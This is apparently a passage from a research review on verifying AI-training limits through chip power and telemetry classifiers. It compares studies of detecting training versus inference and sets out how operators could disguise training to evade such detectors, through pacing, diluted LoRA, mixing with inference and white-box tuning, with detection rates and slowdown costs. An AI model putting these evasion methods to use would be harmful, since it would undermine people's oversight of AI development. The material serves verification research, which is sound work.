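Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones fixed. This makes $N_t$ in the formula above very small, so the backward pass shrinks to about the size of the forward pass. The update shrinks much more. If the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier example gets 40 million added weights, the update moves 0.64 gigabytes instead of 128, and the dip lasts about a tenth of a millisecond instead of 27. Copies of the model also have fewer gradients to exchange. The remaining work is one large matrix multiplication after another, which looks much like continuous prefill.

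Other fine-tuning can produce larger power swings than ordinary training. Ko and Zhu report that early in fine-tuning, power rises and falls at a slower 0.3 to 0.7 Hz and drops by about 80% between phases. Later, they say, power stays high and steady, which they attribute to lower learning rates. That explanation is doubtful, because the learning rate sets the size of each weight change and doesn't affect the amount of computation.

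An operator can also use asynchronous training, in which chips continue without waiting for the latest update. This removes the shared pause but lets the copies of the model differ. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous training can reduce accuracy and make training converge less well. DiLoCo, a method designed for slow networks, is a compromise in which groups of chips train separately and average their results only occasionally. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it with an exchange every 500 steps, and total traffic between their two machines fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

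They did not measure power, but the chips inside each group still work in lockstep, so a meter on one large group should record the usual regular swings in power. A meter covering 100 such groups, each out of step with the others, would probably record swings about a tenth as large as if the groups were synchronised. For runs like these, the position of the meter matters more than its precision. Kimpson and colleagues' detection results exclude runs that abandon synchronous steps.

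If the groups are at distant sites, there may be no meter. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers an operator who splits a run among many small clusters, each below the size that its draft treaty requires states to register. The treaty already forbade splitting a run this way, but inspectors who found one cluster would have had little proof of a violation. MIRI has therefore added a requirement to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. In its simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and requires five times as many sites. MIRI relies on chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections to find the remaining sites.

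### Reinforcement learning consists mostly of generation

Reinforcement learning is the main method for training models to reason through long problems. In each step, the model generates answers to a batch of problems (a phase called rollout), a program or another model scores them, and the chips update the weights to favour the better answers. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides each step into decode, prefill and training work, of which only the training work changes the weights.

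Rollout takes up about half of each step or more. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured its share at 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer reasoning. Earlier studies they survey put it at about 70%, 85% and, for very long answers, over 90%. *SortedRL* (2026) cites 15 to 20 minutes for one rollout phase of a 32-billion-weight reasoning model, so a verifier who recorded five minutes of such a run could easily see only generation.

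Meter readings also depend on how the operator divides the work among its chips. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, distinguish three arrangements. Generation and training can take turns on the same chips, use separate pools that wait for each other, or run at the same time in separate pools.

In the first arrangement, power draw may peak during training instead of dipping. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes power recordings from runs on a single GPU with a 600-watt limit. The GPU averaged 200–300 watts, with regular spikes during the backward passes.

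With separate pools, the generating chips look like inference servers the whole time. The clearest figures come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which breaks down by stage the energy use of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3's generating chips drew an estimated 600 watts each, and Morrison and colleagues call the generator functionally identical to a large inference service. The training chips sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for answers, and averaged 130–220 watts. The low end of that range is hardly distinguishable from the draw of an idle H100.

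Some differences from ordinary serving remain. In a synchronous run, all the answers in a batch start together, and chips that finish early wait for the longest answers. Power falls as fewer answers remain in progress, so each rollout should end with a gradual decline in power, followed by a burst of training. A verifier could look for that pattern over an hour or more. However, asynchronous runs would largely erase the pattern because they fill the waiting time with new work.

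Power levels don't reliably identify a workload either, because they depend on the chip's clock speed. Sharma and colleagues cut energy use per trained token by up to 28% by lowering clock speeds, with almost no slowdown in training. An operator might do this only to save electricity, and its chips' power draw would then no longer match recordings made at the default settings.

### How much generation counts as training?

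For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model, generation used 87% of the energy of the final training stages, but only about 5% of the energy for the finished model, because the initial training on text used far more. The developers also had existing models write training examples. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this caused 675 tonnes of carbon emissions, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the family's final training runs combined. If this synthetic data is included, generation used about half the energy.

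Olmo 3 is an open research model, and its mix may differ from that of the largest commercial models. Morrison and colleagues expect these costs to grow and note that developers report almost none of them. Longer reasoning requires generating more tokens, so generation's share is probably rising in leading models.

A limit in FLOP measures a workload very differently from a power meter. For a model with $N$ parameters, generating $D$ tokens takes about $2ND$ operations, and training on them takes $6ND$. If the operator trains on each answer once, generation is therefore a quarter of the arithmetic. It can still take most of the time and energy, because decode leaves the arithmetic units waiting for memory. The training chips for the Olmo reasoning model processed 18.7 billion tokens, which by this estimate took about $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and generation added at least $1.2 \times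 10^{21}$. The total is below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP, although the model's final stages occupied H100s for about 97,000 GPU-hours.

A rule could count generation as training whenever its outputs later change a model's weights. But chips do the same work when they generate outputs for customers, so a verifier can't tell from the power draw where the outputs go. The verifier would need records of the data, or a network tap to detect updated weights arriving at the generating chips after each step.

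The alternative is to count only the computation that changes weights. This is closer to what a meter can detect, and it would still restrict reinforcement learning, which cannot work without weight updates. It would not restrict the generation of synthetic data, and the verifier would have to find the few chips doing training among many doing ordinary inference. If the training chips were at another site, a meter at the inference site would correctly show inference for the entire run.

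## How well can a classifier recognise training on a single chip?

Supercomputer operators wanted to recognise programs by their power draw to catch misuse well before anyone applied the idea to AI agreements. In a 2014 case, for example, researchers mined cryptocurrency on a machine belonging to the US National Science Foundation. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) describes an experiment from 2015–2017 in which a single sensor on the electricity supply to a 36-server rack recorded the current 120 times a second. When one program ran at a time, the classifier recognised three of ten scientific benchmark programs perfectly, but it recognised only 3% of the recordings of another program, whose current had no distinctive pattern. The classifier could identify only programs from its training data, and Copos and Peisert did not test users who tried to hide what they were running.

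In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (2021), Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the experiment on an IBM server with external meters between the server and the wall socket. Macro-F1, a score averaged over programs so that each counts equally, was 98% when each program always ran in the same configuration. It was about 85% in another test, which used different versions of the programs and varied the number of parallel threads.

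In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied 3,430 AI training jobs on GPUs, covering 26 neural-network designs. They took one-minute samples of seven sensor readings, including power. Their best classifier identified the correct design in 93% of samples from the middle of a job. For samples from the first minute, the best result was 83%, probably because many jobs begin by loading data in the same way. The results show that sensor readings can indicate which network a chip is training, but because every job was training, the study did not test whether the readings can distinguish training from other work.

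### Random forests and held-out tests

The best classifier in that study was a random forest, and both of the main 2026 studies used one too. A random forest works on features, which are numbers calculated from each recording, such as the average power, how much the power varies, or how strongly it repeats after two seconds. Each decision tree in the forest sorts the recording with a series of yes-or-no questions about these features. It might first check whether the power varies by more than a tenth of its average and, if so, whether it dips at regular intervals.

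A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. A forest therefore combines several hundred trees, each grown from a random sample of the recordings, with each question chosen from a random subset of the features. The score $s(x)$ is the share of trees that classify a recording as training. The verifier compares this score with a threshold, which is one half by default.

A forest can come close to memorising its training data, so only its score on other recordings is informative. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the recordings into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested on every part. The score depends heavily on how they divide the data. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, cut each run into 30-second windows that start 15 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows share half their data. If they had divided the windows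 at random, nearly every test window would have shared half its data with a training window.

They avoided this by keeping all the windows of a run in the same part. A second run of the same program could still be in the training data, so the test measures how well the forest recognises programs it has already seen. Gargiulo and Kulp set a harder test by holding out every recording of a given language model. Tang and colleagues counted each GPU in a multi-GPU job as a separate sample. Unless they kept all the samples from a job together, their 93% result partly depends on near-copies shared between the training and test data.

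### Nine telemetry signals on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari collected on-chip telemetry from 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights spread over several GPUs. Another 352 runs were inference. The remaining 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. The nine GPU models ranged from a laptop card with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 gigabytes.

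They turned each window into 166 features. Most are simple statistics, thirteen for each of the nine signals. Others measure how strongly a signal correlates with its own values a few seconds earlier, how fast memory use grows, and how long memory takes to reach a steady level after the job starts. One forest uses all 166 features to separate AI work from everything else. A second forest then sorts whatever the first labels as AI into training and inference. It is not given the absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed, because it might otherwise learn that a certain wattage means training on one particular card.

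The classifier labelled 98.21% of the windows correctly. Rahman and Tajdari present this as a baseline for operators who hide nothing, but the test covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, and 421 of the training runs were disguised. The detection rate of 98.90% and the false-alarm rate of 3.06% come from the same mixed test. A more suitable figure for honest operators is 97.6%, the average accuracy when the researchers trained the classifier only on undisguised work and tested it on a workload left out of the training data.

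The type of classifier mattered little as long as it could combine features in more complex ways than a weighted sum. XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, reached 98.14% accuracy, while logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, reached only 89.81%. Window length mattered even less. Accuracy was 98.15% with five seconds of data and 98.2–99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes.

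Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether a simple rule based on operations per byte could replace the classifier. On an H100, they measured 286 configurations that were not training, mostly inference with image and language models. Of these, 101 fell within the range typical of training, and prefill in a 32-bit format matched training almost exactly. Such a rule would flag a lot of ordinary inference, so the classifier relies on how the signals change over time.

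### Transfer to other chips

A verifier will often encounter GPU models missing from the classifier's training data. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari left out each of nine GPU models in turn, training the forest on the other eight and testing it on the one left out. Accuracy was 100% on eight of the nine and above 99% on the B200. These scores are higher than the 97.6% for unfamiliar workloads, which suggests that new programs are harder for the classifier than new chips. In the GPU tests, the forest had usually seen the same programs running on the other models.

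Training a classifier on only one GPU model gave much worse results in some cases. Classifiers trained on one data-centre GPU were consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but those trained on a consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs, which is worse than chance. The cause may be the narrower range of work in their training data rather than the electronics, since consumer cards have less memory and could not run the larger AI models.

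Rahman and Tajdari consider this irrelevant to governance because a regulator can collect data from many kinds of chip, but it matters for research on a small budget. Rahman's follow-up project with external sensors, described on Manifund, budgets for six consumer RTX 3090s, so its results will need checking on data-centre hardware before a verifier can rely on them. All the chips tested so far are from NVIDIA, so there is no evidence yet for chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei.

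The main limitation of the 98.2% figure for power metering is that an outside meter can measure only one of the nine signals. Rahman and Tajdari also note that they did not test inference servers handling many users at once. This is the most common permitted work in a commercial data centre, and the classifier's false-alarm rate on it is unknown.

### A current probe on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp measured only the current in the supply cable of one H200 NVL. They ran 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, using each for inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that accumulates gradients over several batches before each update. They added 25 workloads unrelated to AI, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and leaving the card idle. They made ten five-second recordings of each of these 93 cases, reloading the model each time, for a total of 930.

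Their classifier also uses one forest to pick out AI work and another to separate training from inference. It uses 30 features, none of which depends on the size of the current. Twenty-two describe the spectrum, which shows how the signal's power divides among slow and fast fluctuations. Fourteen of these are the shares of power in bands from 20 Hz to 8 MHz. The remaining eight of the 30 describe how the strength of the fluctuations rises and falls over the five seconds, including how regularly that pattern repeats and how much of the time the card is quiet.

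Tested on language models that it had not seen, the classifier was right for 97% of recordings. Since 510 of the 930 recordings are training, labelling everything as training would give 55%. Macro-F1 exposes this kind of shortcut. For each class, let $P$ be the share of recordings given that label that deserve it, and $R$ the share of recordings in the class that receive the label. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

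and macro-F1 is the plain average over training, inference and non-AI work. Labelling everything as training would score 0.24, because the other two classes would each score zero. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier scored 0.955.

Fluctuations faster than 20,000 Hz carry only about 0.4% of the signal's power during inference and during the forward and backward passes of training, and 1.5% during the optimizer update. This is probably because little of the chip's work changes that fast, and capacitors on the card smooth out much of what does. Gargiulo and Kulp mostly processed eight texts of 512 tokens at a time. By a rough calculation, a forward pass on a batch of that size takes about 0.13 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights, at half the chip's peak speed. If the model has 32 layers, each takes about 4 milliseconds, so the pattern of work repeats about 240 times a second. The large matrix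 multiplications inside a layer last a fraction of a millisecond each, which adds fluctuations of a few thousand hertz.

The same arithmetic may help explain why the phases of work differ most clearly below 200 Hz. A layer takes about twice as long in the backward pass as in the forward pass, so its pattern in the backward pass would repeat about 120 times a second. Inference has no backward pass, so it would lack this pattern. The quiet optimizer update is still the clearest sign of training. An idle card is also quiet, but the spectrum distinguishes it from an update because its recordings consist mainly of high-frequency noise and a steady tone at 500,000 Hz.

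Differences of two or three percentage points between the published accuracy figures are probably due to chance. When Gargiulo and Kulp thinned the recordings to 76,000 readings a second, accuracy was 92.1%. It was 2.5 percentage points higher at half that rate, even though having less data can't have helped.

The 930 recordings also cover only 93 distinct workloads, each repeated ten times, so they are not 930 independent tests. An error rate of 3.4% means about 32 mistakes, which could be isolated errors or could come from three workloads that the classifier gets wrong nearly every time. A verifier can correct isolated errors by requiring several flags in a row before raising an alarm, but this would not prevent repeated false alarms for an operator who routinely runs one of those three workloads.

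The recordings made the classifier's task easier in some respects. Each training recording contains at least one complete update, which is easy to arrange when a step takes about a second, but a five-second recording of a run with ten-second steps would often contain none. The inference recordings are also unlike a real service, because they consist of forward passes repeated in a loop, as in prefill, with the same batch size as training and no decode. This design isolates the effect of training well, because the two kinds of recording differ only in the task.

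### What counts as similar to training?

Both studies gave their classifiers examples of training and of other work. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, instead used a one-class method on a single GPU. A one-class method learns what one kind of work looks like and measures how far any new recording is from it. In this case, it learned from the GPU's power draw while training Llama, Meta's family of language models.

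Training runs of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, were close to the reference, even though the reference included no Qwen models. Inference was farther away, as the method requires, but so was the training of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, fell near the boundary.

The result for Qwen agrees with Gargiulo and Kulp's finding that training looks alike across language models. The result for ResNet-50 shows that this resemblance does not extend to all models, so a detector built around language models could miss other training. That might be acceptable in an agreement aimed at the largest language models, but it would be a serious gap in one that restricts all training above a compute threshold, since an image or video model can exceed the threshold too.

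### An independent test on new recordings

All of these scores come from recordings that the same team made with the same equipment. Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's method on his own recordings, which he made with the same type of equipment from the same company but with different workloads. He recorded a small language model with 168 million weights during training, decode, and prefill.

Kimpson downloaded the published recordings and fitted two forests to them using the published method. One, which Gargiulo and Kulp call the genuine forest, learns only from the 930 recordings of undisguised workloads. The other, the hardened forest, also learns from 680 recordings of disguised training. He then applied both to his own five-second recordings, with the threshold at one half.

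| Kimpson's recordings | Genuine forest: flagged as training | Hardened forest: flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |

Both forests recognised honest training perfectly on a model far smaller than any they had learned from. They classified prefill, the stage in which a chip processes prompts, in opposite ways. The hardened forest would have raised a false alarm on every prefill recording.

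It is surprising that prefill was mistaken for training, because Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings imitate prefill and contain no decode. One likely reason is the extra training data, which includes disguised runs that consist largely of forward passes with a little training mixed in. A forest that learns to label these runs as training may do the same with forward passes in general. Model size may also matter, since a small model finishes each layer sooner, which shifts its pattern to higher frequencies. The 0% for decode does not show that either forest recognised decode as inference, because the classifier could also have mistaken those recordings for non-AI work.

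Kimpson's test has its own weaknesses. All the prefill data came from one run of about 15 minutes. He also rebuilt the forests, using 25 features instead of the original 30 and a much lower sampling rate. On Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, his versions reached 90.8% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.891, below the published 97% and 0.955. His recordings lacked an anti-alias filter, so features above about 10,000 Hz are not strictly comparable. The original hardened forest might have done better on prefill.

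Another of his results makes it unlikely that the equipment was the whole problem. Kimpson made 300 new recordings on his own card, following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, and trained a fresh classifier on them. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.933 on those recordings but flagged 100% of his prefill as training. A classifier that had prefill from the same run among its examples of permitted work flagged 4%. The card and the probe were the same, but only the second classifier had been trained on examples of the permitted work it later had to judge.

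### How far to trust an accuracy figure

Cross-validation measures performance on new samples of the kinds of work already in the collection. Holding out whole language models makes the test harder, but the held-out models still ran the same program, with texts of the same length, in the same laboratory. A macro-F1 of 0.955 therefore gives little indication of how well the classifier will work when an operator serves a different model with different software.

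An average can also hide a complete failure on one kind of work. Kimpson set a pass mark in advance of interpreting the results, under which a forest could flag at most 20% of permitted inference. The hardened forest passed with 16.7%, but only because 850 of the 1,020 inference recordings were decode. If $q$ is the share of prefill in the recordings, the overall false-alarm rate is

$$q \times 100\% + (1-q) \times 0\%,$$

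which is simply $q$. With equal amounts of prefill and decode, the same forest would have failed with 50%. Some operators assign prefill to separate chips, and there the forest would raise alarms all day.

Going back to the genuine forest is not a good solution. It handled prefill well, but it completely missed one form of disguised training that the hardened forest caught. Kimpson points out that a verifier with only the two forests could not have predicted how either would classify prefill.

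Before using any of these classifiers to accuse an operator, a verifier would therefore need its false-alarm rate for each permitted workload, measured on the operator's own chips. Kimpson could run his test because Gargiulo and Kulp had published their recordings and method. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, argues that rival states would in any case need a detector that both sides can inspect. An operator could then try the detector on its own permitted work and object to false alarms before an agreement took effect, but it could also search for forms of training that the detector misses.

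## What happens when an operator disguises training as permitted work?

An operator can't alter the readings from a verifier's own probe, but it can reshape training so that the chip's power draw looks more like inference or some other permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari tested their single-chip classifiers against such disguises, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson later tried five disguises of his own.

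Most of the disguises affect the signal in one of four ways:

- Slowing or pacing the work lowers the power draw or makes it irregular, which weakens the training rhythm.
- Spreading out the optimizer update breaks up the quiet dip that most clearly marks training.
- Mixing training with real inference leaves both patterns in the recording, with inference filling most of it.
- Imitating another workload, such as cryptocurrency mining, adds a rhythm that belongs to permitted work.

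Both teams tested each disguise against two classifiers. The first was trained only on recordings of undisguised workloads. The second, a hardened classifier, was also trained on every disguise except the one being tested. It represents a verifier who has anticipated many tricks but not the one the operator uses.

| Disguise | Rahman and Tajdari, honest examples only | Rahman and Tajdari, hardened | Gargiulo and Kulp, honest examples only | Gargiulo and Kulp, hardened |
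|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing or pacing the work | 0–100% | 59–100% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Spreading out the update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixing full training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | not reported | 43% | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Imitating other work | 18–36% | 99–100% | not tested | not tested |

The table gives detection rates on single GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's ranges run from the least to the most detectable disguise of each type, while Gargiulo and Kulp's are 95% confidence intervals. The 43% rate comes from a harder test, in which the operator had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

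Spreading out the update did not help the operator at all, probably because the chip still has to do the whole update. The same total quiet time appears in the recording, split into smaller pieces.

### Five rounds against on-chip telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari ran their test in five rounds. In each round, they designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on them. This produced 20 families of disguise. After training on examples of a family, the classifier detected that family every time.

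Detection rates varied more when the classifier was tested on a family held out of its training data. For the 18 families designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, the average detection rate was 95.2%. But this average counts every family equally, and a real operator would choose whichever works best. The rate was below 90% for three of the 18, and the classifier caught only 59.1% of training that kept the chip lightly loaded.

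Disguises spread over several GPUs did much worse, with the classifier catching at least 99.6% of them on machines with up to eight GPUs. This is encouraging because large training runs need many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the high detection rate to the distinctive traffic between GPUs during training. But none of their nine readings measures the direct links between GPUs, so the classifier must have detected that traffic through its effects on other readings. All four multi-GPU families also come from the fourth round, before the operator could study the classifier.

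In the fifth round, Rahman and Tajdari gave the operator full access to the fourth-round classifier (a white-box test). The most successful disguise cut the classifier's detection rate to 6%. They then retrained the classifier on some of the white-box disguises and tested it on the others. It caught 87% of disguised full fine-tuning and 43% of disguised LoRA on average.

The 43–87% figure therefore applies to an operator that has studied an out-of-date version of the classifier. If the operator can study the version in use, the 6% figure is more relevant. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether more white-box rounds would make the classifier generally resistant, or whether an operator with access can always defeat it. Their disguises used only a standard AI programming framework, so an operator that wrote its own low-level GPU programs might disguise training better.

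Some disguises increased power use outside the GPU. On the desktop computer that Rahman and Tajdari connected to a smart plug, the parts other than the GPU drew 68–80 watts during honest work. They drew 180–230 watts under four families of disguise, including two that mixed training with inference, because the main processor was busy. A meter on the whole server would register this increase, but the GPU's own sensors could not. More efficient software might eliminate the increase.

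### Four disguises against a current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of disguised training, covering four disguises on each of their 17 language models. Their hardened classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, diluted LoRA, 48–88% of the time. Diluted LoRA places small LoRA updates among long stretches of real inference.

A diluted LoRA update lasts about 50 milliseconds, or 1% of a five-second recording, so it barely changes the classifier's features, which summarise the whole recording. When the classifier had been trained on diluted LoRA from other language models, it detected 86–100% of it, which suggests that the unfamiliar disguise hurt detection more than the unfamiliar model did.

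Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself. Let $e(t)$ be the strength of the current's fluctuations in successive half-millisecond frames, and $\bar{e}(t)$ its average over 20 milliseconds. The depth of the deepest dip is

$$\text{depth} = 1 - \frac{\min_t \bar{e}(t)}{\operatorname{median}(e)}.$$

The rule changes a recording's label from inference to training if the dip's depth exceeds a threshold and most of the signal's power during the dip is below 10,000 Hz. The frequency condition excludes moments when the chip is idle. Diluted LoRA typically gives a depth of 0.68, well above the hardened classifier's threshold of 0.32. With the rule added, the classifier caught at least 98% of diluted LoRA recordings.

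The calibration makes the rule look somewhat better than it is. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the lowest threshold at which the rule relabelled none of their honest inference and non-AI recordings, so it could not add any false alarms on those recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule raised the hardened classifier's false-alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points. A continuously monitored card produces 17,280 five-second recordings a day, so this increase would add about 430 false alarms per card per day.

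They also wrote the rule after seeing which disguise evaded detection, so the 98% doesn't show how well the detector would handle an unforeseen one. The rule's false-alarm rate on an ordinary chatbot server is also unknown, because their recordings of honest inference contained no decode.

Kimpson tried a different kind of mixing, in which training and inference run on one card as separate programs. Gargiulo and Kulp's genuine forest entirely missed the run in which neither program paused for the other. Their hardened forest caught it but also flagged every recording of honest prefill.

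A classifier that Kimpson fitted to recordings from the monitored card did better. He held out each of five types of disguise in turn, and the classifier caught every recording of four of them. The fifth type perturbed the timing of the training steps, and the classifier caught 76% of its least detectable run. But a small change in permitted work could set off alarms. The alarm threshold was zero because the classifier gave a score of exactly zero to nearly all the permitted recordings used to set the threshold. Any recording identified as AI work was therefore flagged if even one of the classifier's 500 decision trees classified it as training.

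Neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested disguises tuned to the detector, and Kimpson did not test diluted LoRA. Gargiulo and Kulp compare their 48–88% with Rahman and Tajdari's 43% and suggest that a faster sensor makes evasion harder. That may be true, but the comparison is not a fair test of the sensors because only Rahman and Tajdari's operator had studied a version of the classifier.

### How much slower is disguised training?

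Gargiulo and Kulp measured the throughput cost of their disguises on four of the 17 models. Compared with honest full fine-tuning, disguised runs processed 28.1% to 69.3% fewer training tokens per second. If a disguise reduces throughput by a fraction $p$, the same training takes

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

times as long on the same chips. This works out at 1.4 times for the cheapest case and 3.3 times for the most expensive.

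Diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise to detect, reduced throughput by 34–69%. The true slowdown is larger, because undisguised LoRA runs much faster than full fine-tuning. LoRA also limits which changes the operator can make to the model. Throughput figures don't capture the whole loss, because disguised training can run at full speed while the model learns less from each token, as Kimpson and colleagues found with disguises meant for facility meters.

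These figures may overstate how much chip time an operator with real customers would waste. Gargiulo and Kulp count only training tokens and treat the inference mixed in with them as a decoy. A company that already runs a large chatbot service could mix training with answers that people pay for. The training would still take longer, but the time spent on inference would not be wasted.

Few other measurements exist for comparison. In *Using Power-Anomalies to Counter Evasive Micro-Architectural Attacks in Embedded Systems*, Wei, Aysu and colleagues studied malware that imitated the power draw of harmless programs on a small computer. Imitation cut the data rate of one attack 36-fold and of another 7-fold. It stopped a third completely, because that attack must access memory very quickly to work. Training has no such minimum speed, so a disguise can slow it but won't make it fail.

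During training, a site's power draw jumps when thousands of GPUs start or pause together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this sign of training as "likely spoofable with small performance penalties", though this is a judgement rather than a measured result.

### Does training's extra energy give it away?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the verifier ultimately has a physical advantage, because the backward pass should make training use about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. They conclude that an operator can move the energy use around or train less, but cannot make training use as little energy per token as inference without giving up the weight updates.

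The argument depends on comparing equal numbers of tokens, and a power meter does not count tokens. Let $e$ be the energy used for one inference token, so that a training token uses $3e$. Suppose an operator declares $D$ tokens of inference but really serves $S$ and trains on $T$. The total energy matches the declaration if

$$eS + 3eT = eD, \qquad\text{or}\qquad T = \frac{D-S}{3}.$$

If training takes three times as much energy per token as serving, an operator that declared 3 billion tokens a day but served only 2.4 billion could train on 200 million tokens a day and still match its expected energy use. With LoRA, whose backward pass takes about as long as its forward pass, the ratio is closer to two, so the operator could train on about 300 million. The verifier could detect this from energy use only if it had an independent count of the tokens served.

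The factor of three also holds only if inference and training use the same energy per operation, which is far from true in decode. An H200 running a model with 8 billion weights reads 16 gigabytes of weights to generate one token for a single user, which takes 3.3 milliseconds and, at 300 watts, about 1 joule. Training at half the chip's peak speed takes about 0.1 milliseconds per token and, at 600 watts, about 0.06 joules, so inference uses about 17 times as much energy per token. If 64 users share each reading of the weights, inference uses roughly 0.02 joules per token, less than training. Whether inference uses more or less energy per token than training therefore depends on how busy the service is.

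Differences in power draw are also smaller than threefold. In the cloud measurements that Rahman and Tajdari cite as support, also summarised in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, the peaks of training and inference differ by only about 18 percentage points of rated power. The gap also depends on the chip. *The xPU-athalon* found that decode drew 75–80% of rated power on AMD's MI300 and SambaNova's chips, well above its level on NVIDIA's.

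The existing detectors do not test the energy argument either. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does not use absolute power levels to separate training from inference, and Gargiulo and Kulp's probe cannot measure total energy. Kimpson and colleagues show that even a correct energy total only narrows the amount of hidden computation to a range.

Some training has no backward pass. Evolution strategies make many slightly altered copies of a model, score each copy's outputs, and shift the weights towards the alterations that scored best. The scoring needs only forward passes, which are the same work as inference. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, describe a version that runs at up to 91% of the speed of pure batch inference. They found it competitive with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, for improving a finished language model's reasoning.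 Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of weights, and report better results than with reinforcement learning.

So far this method is mainly used to adjust existing models. Sarkar and colleagues did train a small language model from scratch, but they used up to about a million altered copies of it with a batch of only 16 pieces of data, which takes far more computation than ordinary training on such a batch. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models tuned this way lose earlier abilities, and criticises Qiu and colleagues for not examining this damage thoroughly.

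None of these papers recorded power for verification, so nobody knows whether the 2026 classifiers would recognise such training. They may well fail to, because they were trained to recognise runs that do contain a backward pass. All that remains of the energy argument is that hidden training uses chip time and electricity that the operator has to take from something else, which makes training harder to hide but not impossible.

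### Can a verifier keep its detector secret?

How well a disguise works and how much overhead it adds both depend on what the operator knows about the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari call their white-box round a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. On this view, operators normally lack that knowledge, so the 95.2% average is the better guide.

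That is reasonable for a cloud company watching its customers, or a regulator watching companies in its own country, because they can keep a detector private and update it without asking anyone. In an agreement between rival states, neither side has reason to trust an alarm from a program it cannot examine. A secret detector could contain mistakes or a deliberate bias, and the accused state would have no way to show it. If both sides insist on inspecting the detector, the operator will normally know how it works without having to steal it. Kimpson and colleagues assume this in their facility-level work, where the operator knows the detector, its settings and the meter's specification.

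Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to, because Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, and an operator could use them to build a similar classifier and practise on that. But the operator could not be sure that a disguise that fooled its copy would also fool the verifier's version, since the two forests in Kimpson's test disagreed completely about the same disguised run.

The two sides could also publish the method but keep the timing of the checks unpredictable. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes choosing random samples from records that the operator has committed to in advance. Random checks of power recordings would force the operator to maintain its disguise all the time, which would take more resources. They would not help against a disguise that reliably evades the published detector, because every sample would look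 like permitted work.

The verifier could store the recordings and test them again later. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught every family of disguise once it had learned from examples, so next year's detector could expose an operator whose disguise works today. However, the verifier would first need examples of the disguise, perhaps from a whistleblower or its own experiments.

### Who would accept the cost?

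Rahman and Tajdari conclude that disguises based on dilution or idle time are uneconomic for the largest training runs. They did not measure how much their disguises slow training, but Gargiulo and Kulp's figures give a rough idea. A run that takes 25,000 H100s three months would take between four and ten months if disguised. To still finish in three months, the operator would need about 35,000 to 81,000 chips. These estimates are extrapolated from fine-tuning on one GPU, and disguising a run on thousands of chips may slow it more.

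A 3.3-fold overhead is a serious handicap for a company racing its competitors. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the overhead cancels about 13 months of progress. A cloud customer pays by the hour, so it would be unlikely to triple its bill to avoid filing a report, although it might pay 40% more to get around a ban.

A state that wants a forbidden model for military use has less reason to be deterred. Training a model with 10^24 operations, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty bans training, takes 1,000 H100s about 23 days at half their peak speed. With the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp measured, it would take 33 to 76 days, which is still far less time than many covert weapons programmes have taken. If the treaty is working, other states are not training such models, so even a slow secret run would put the cheater ahead.

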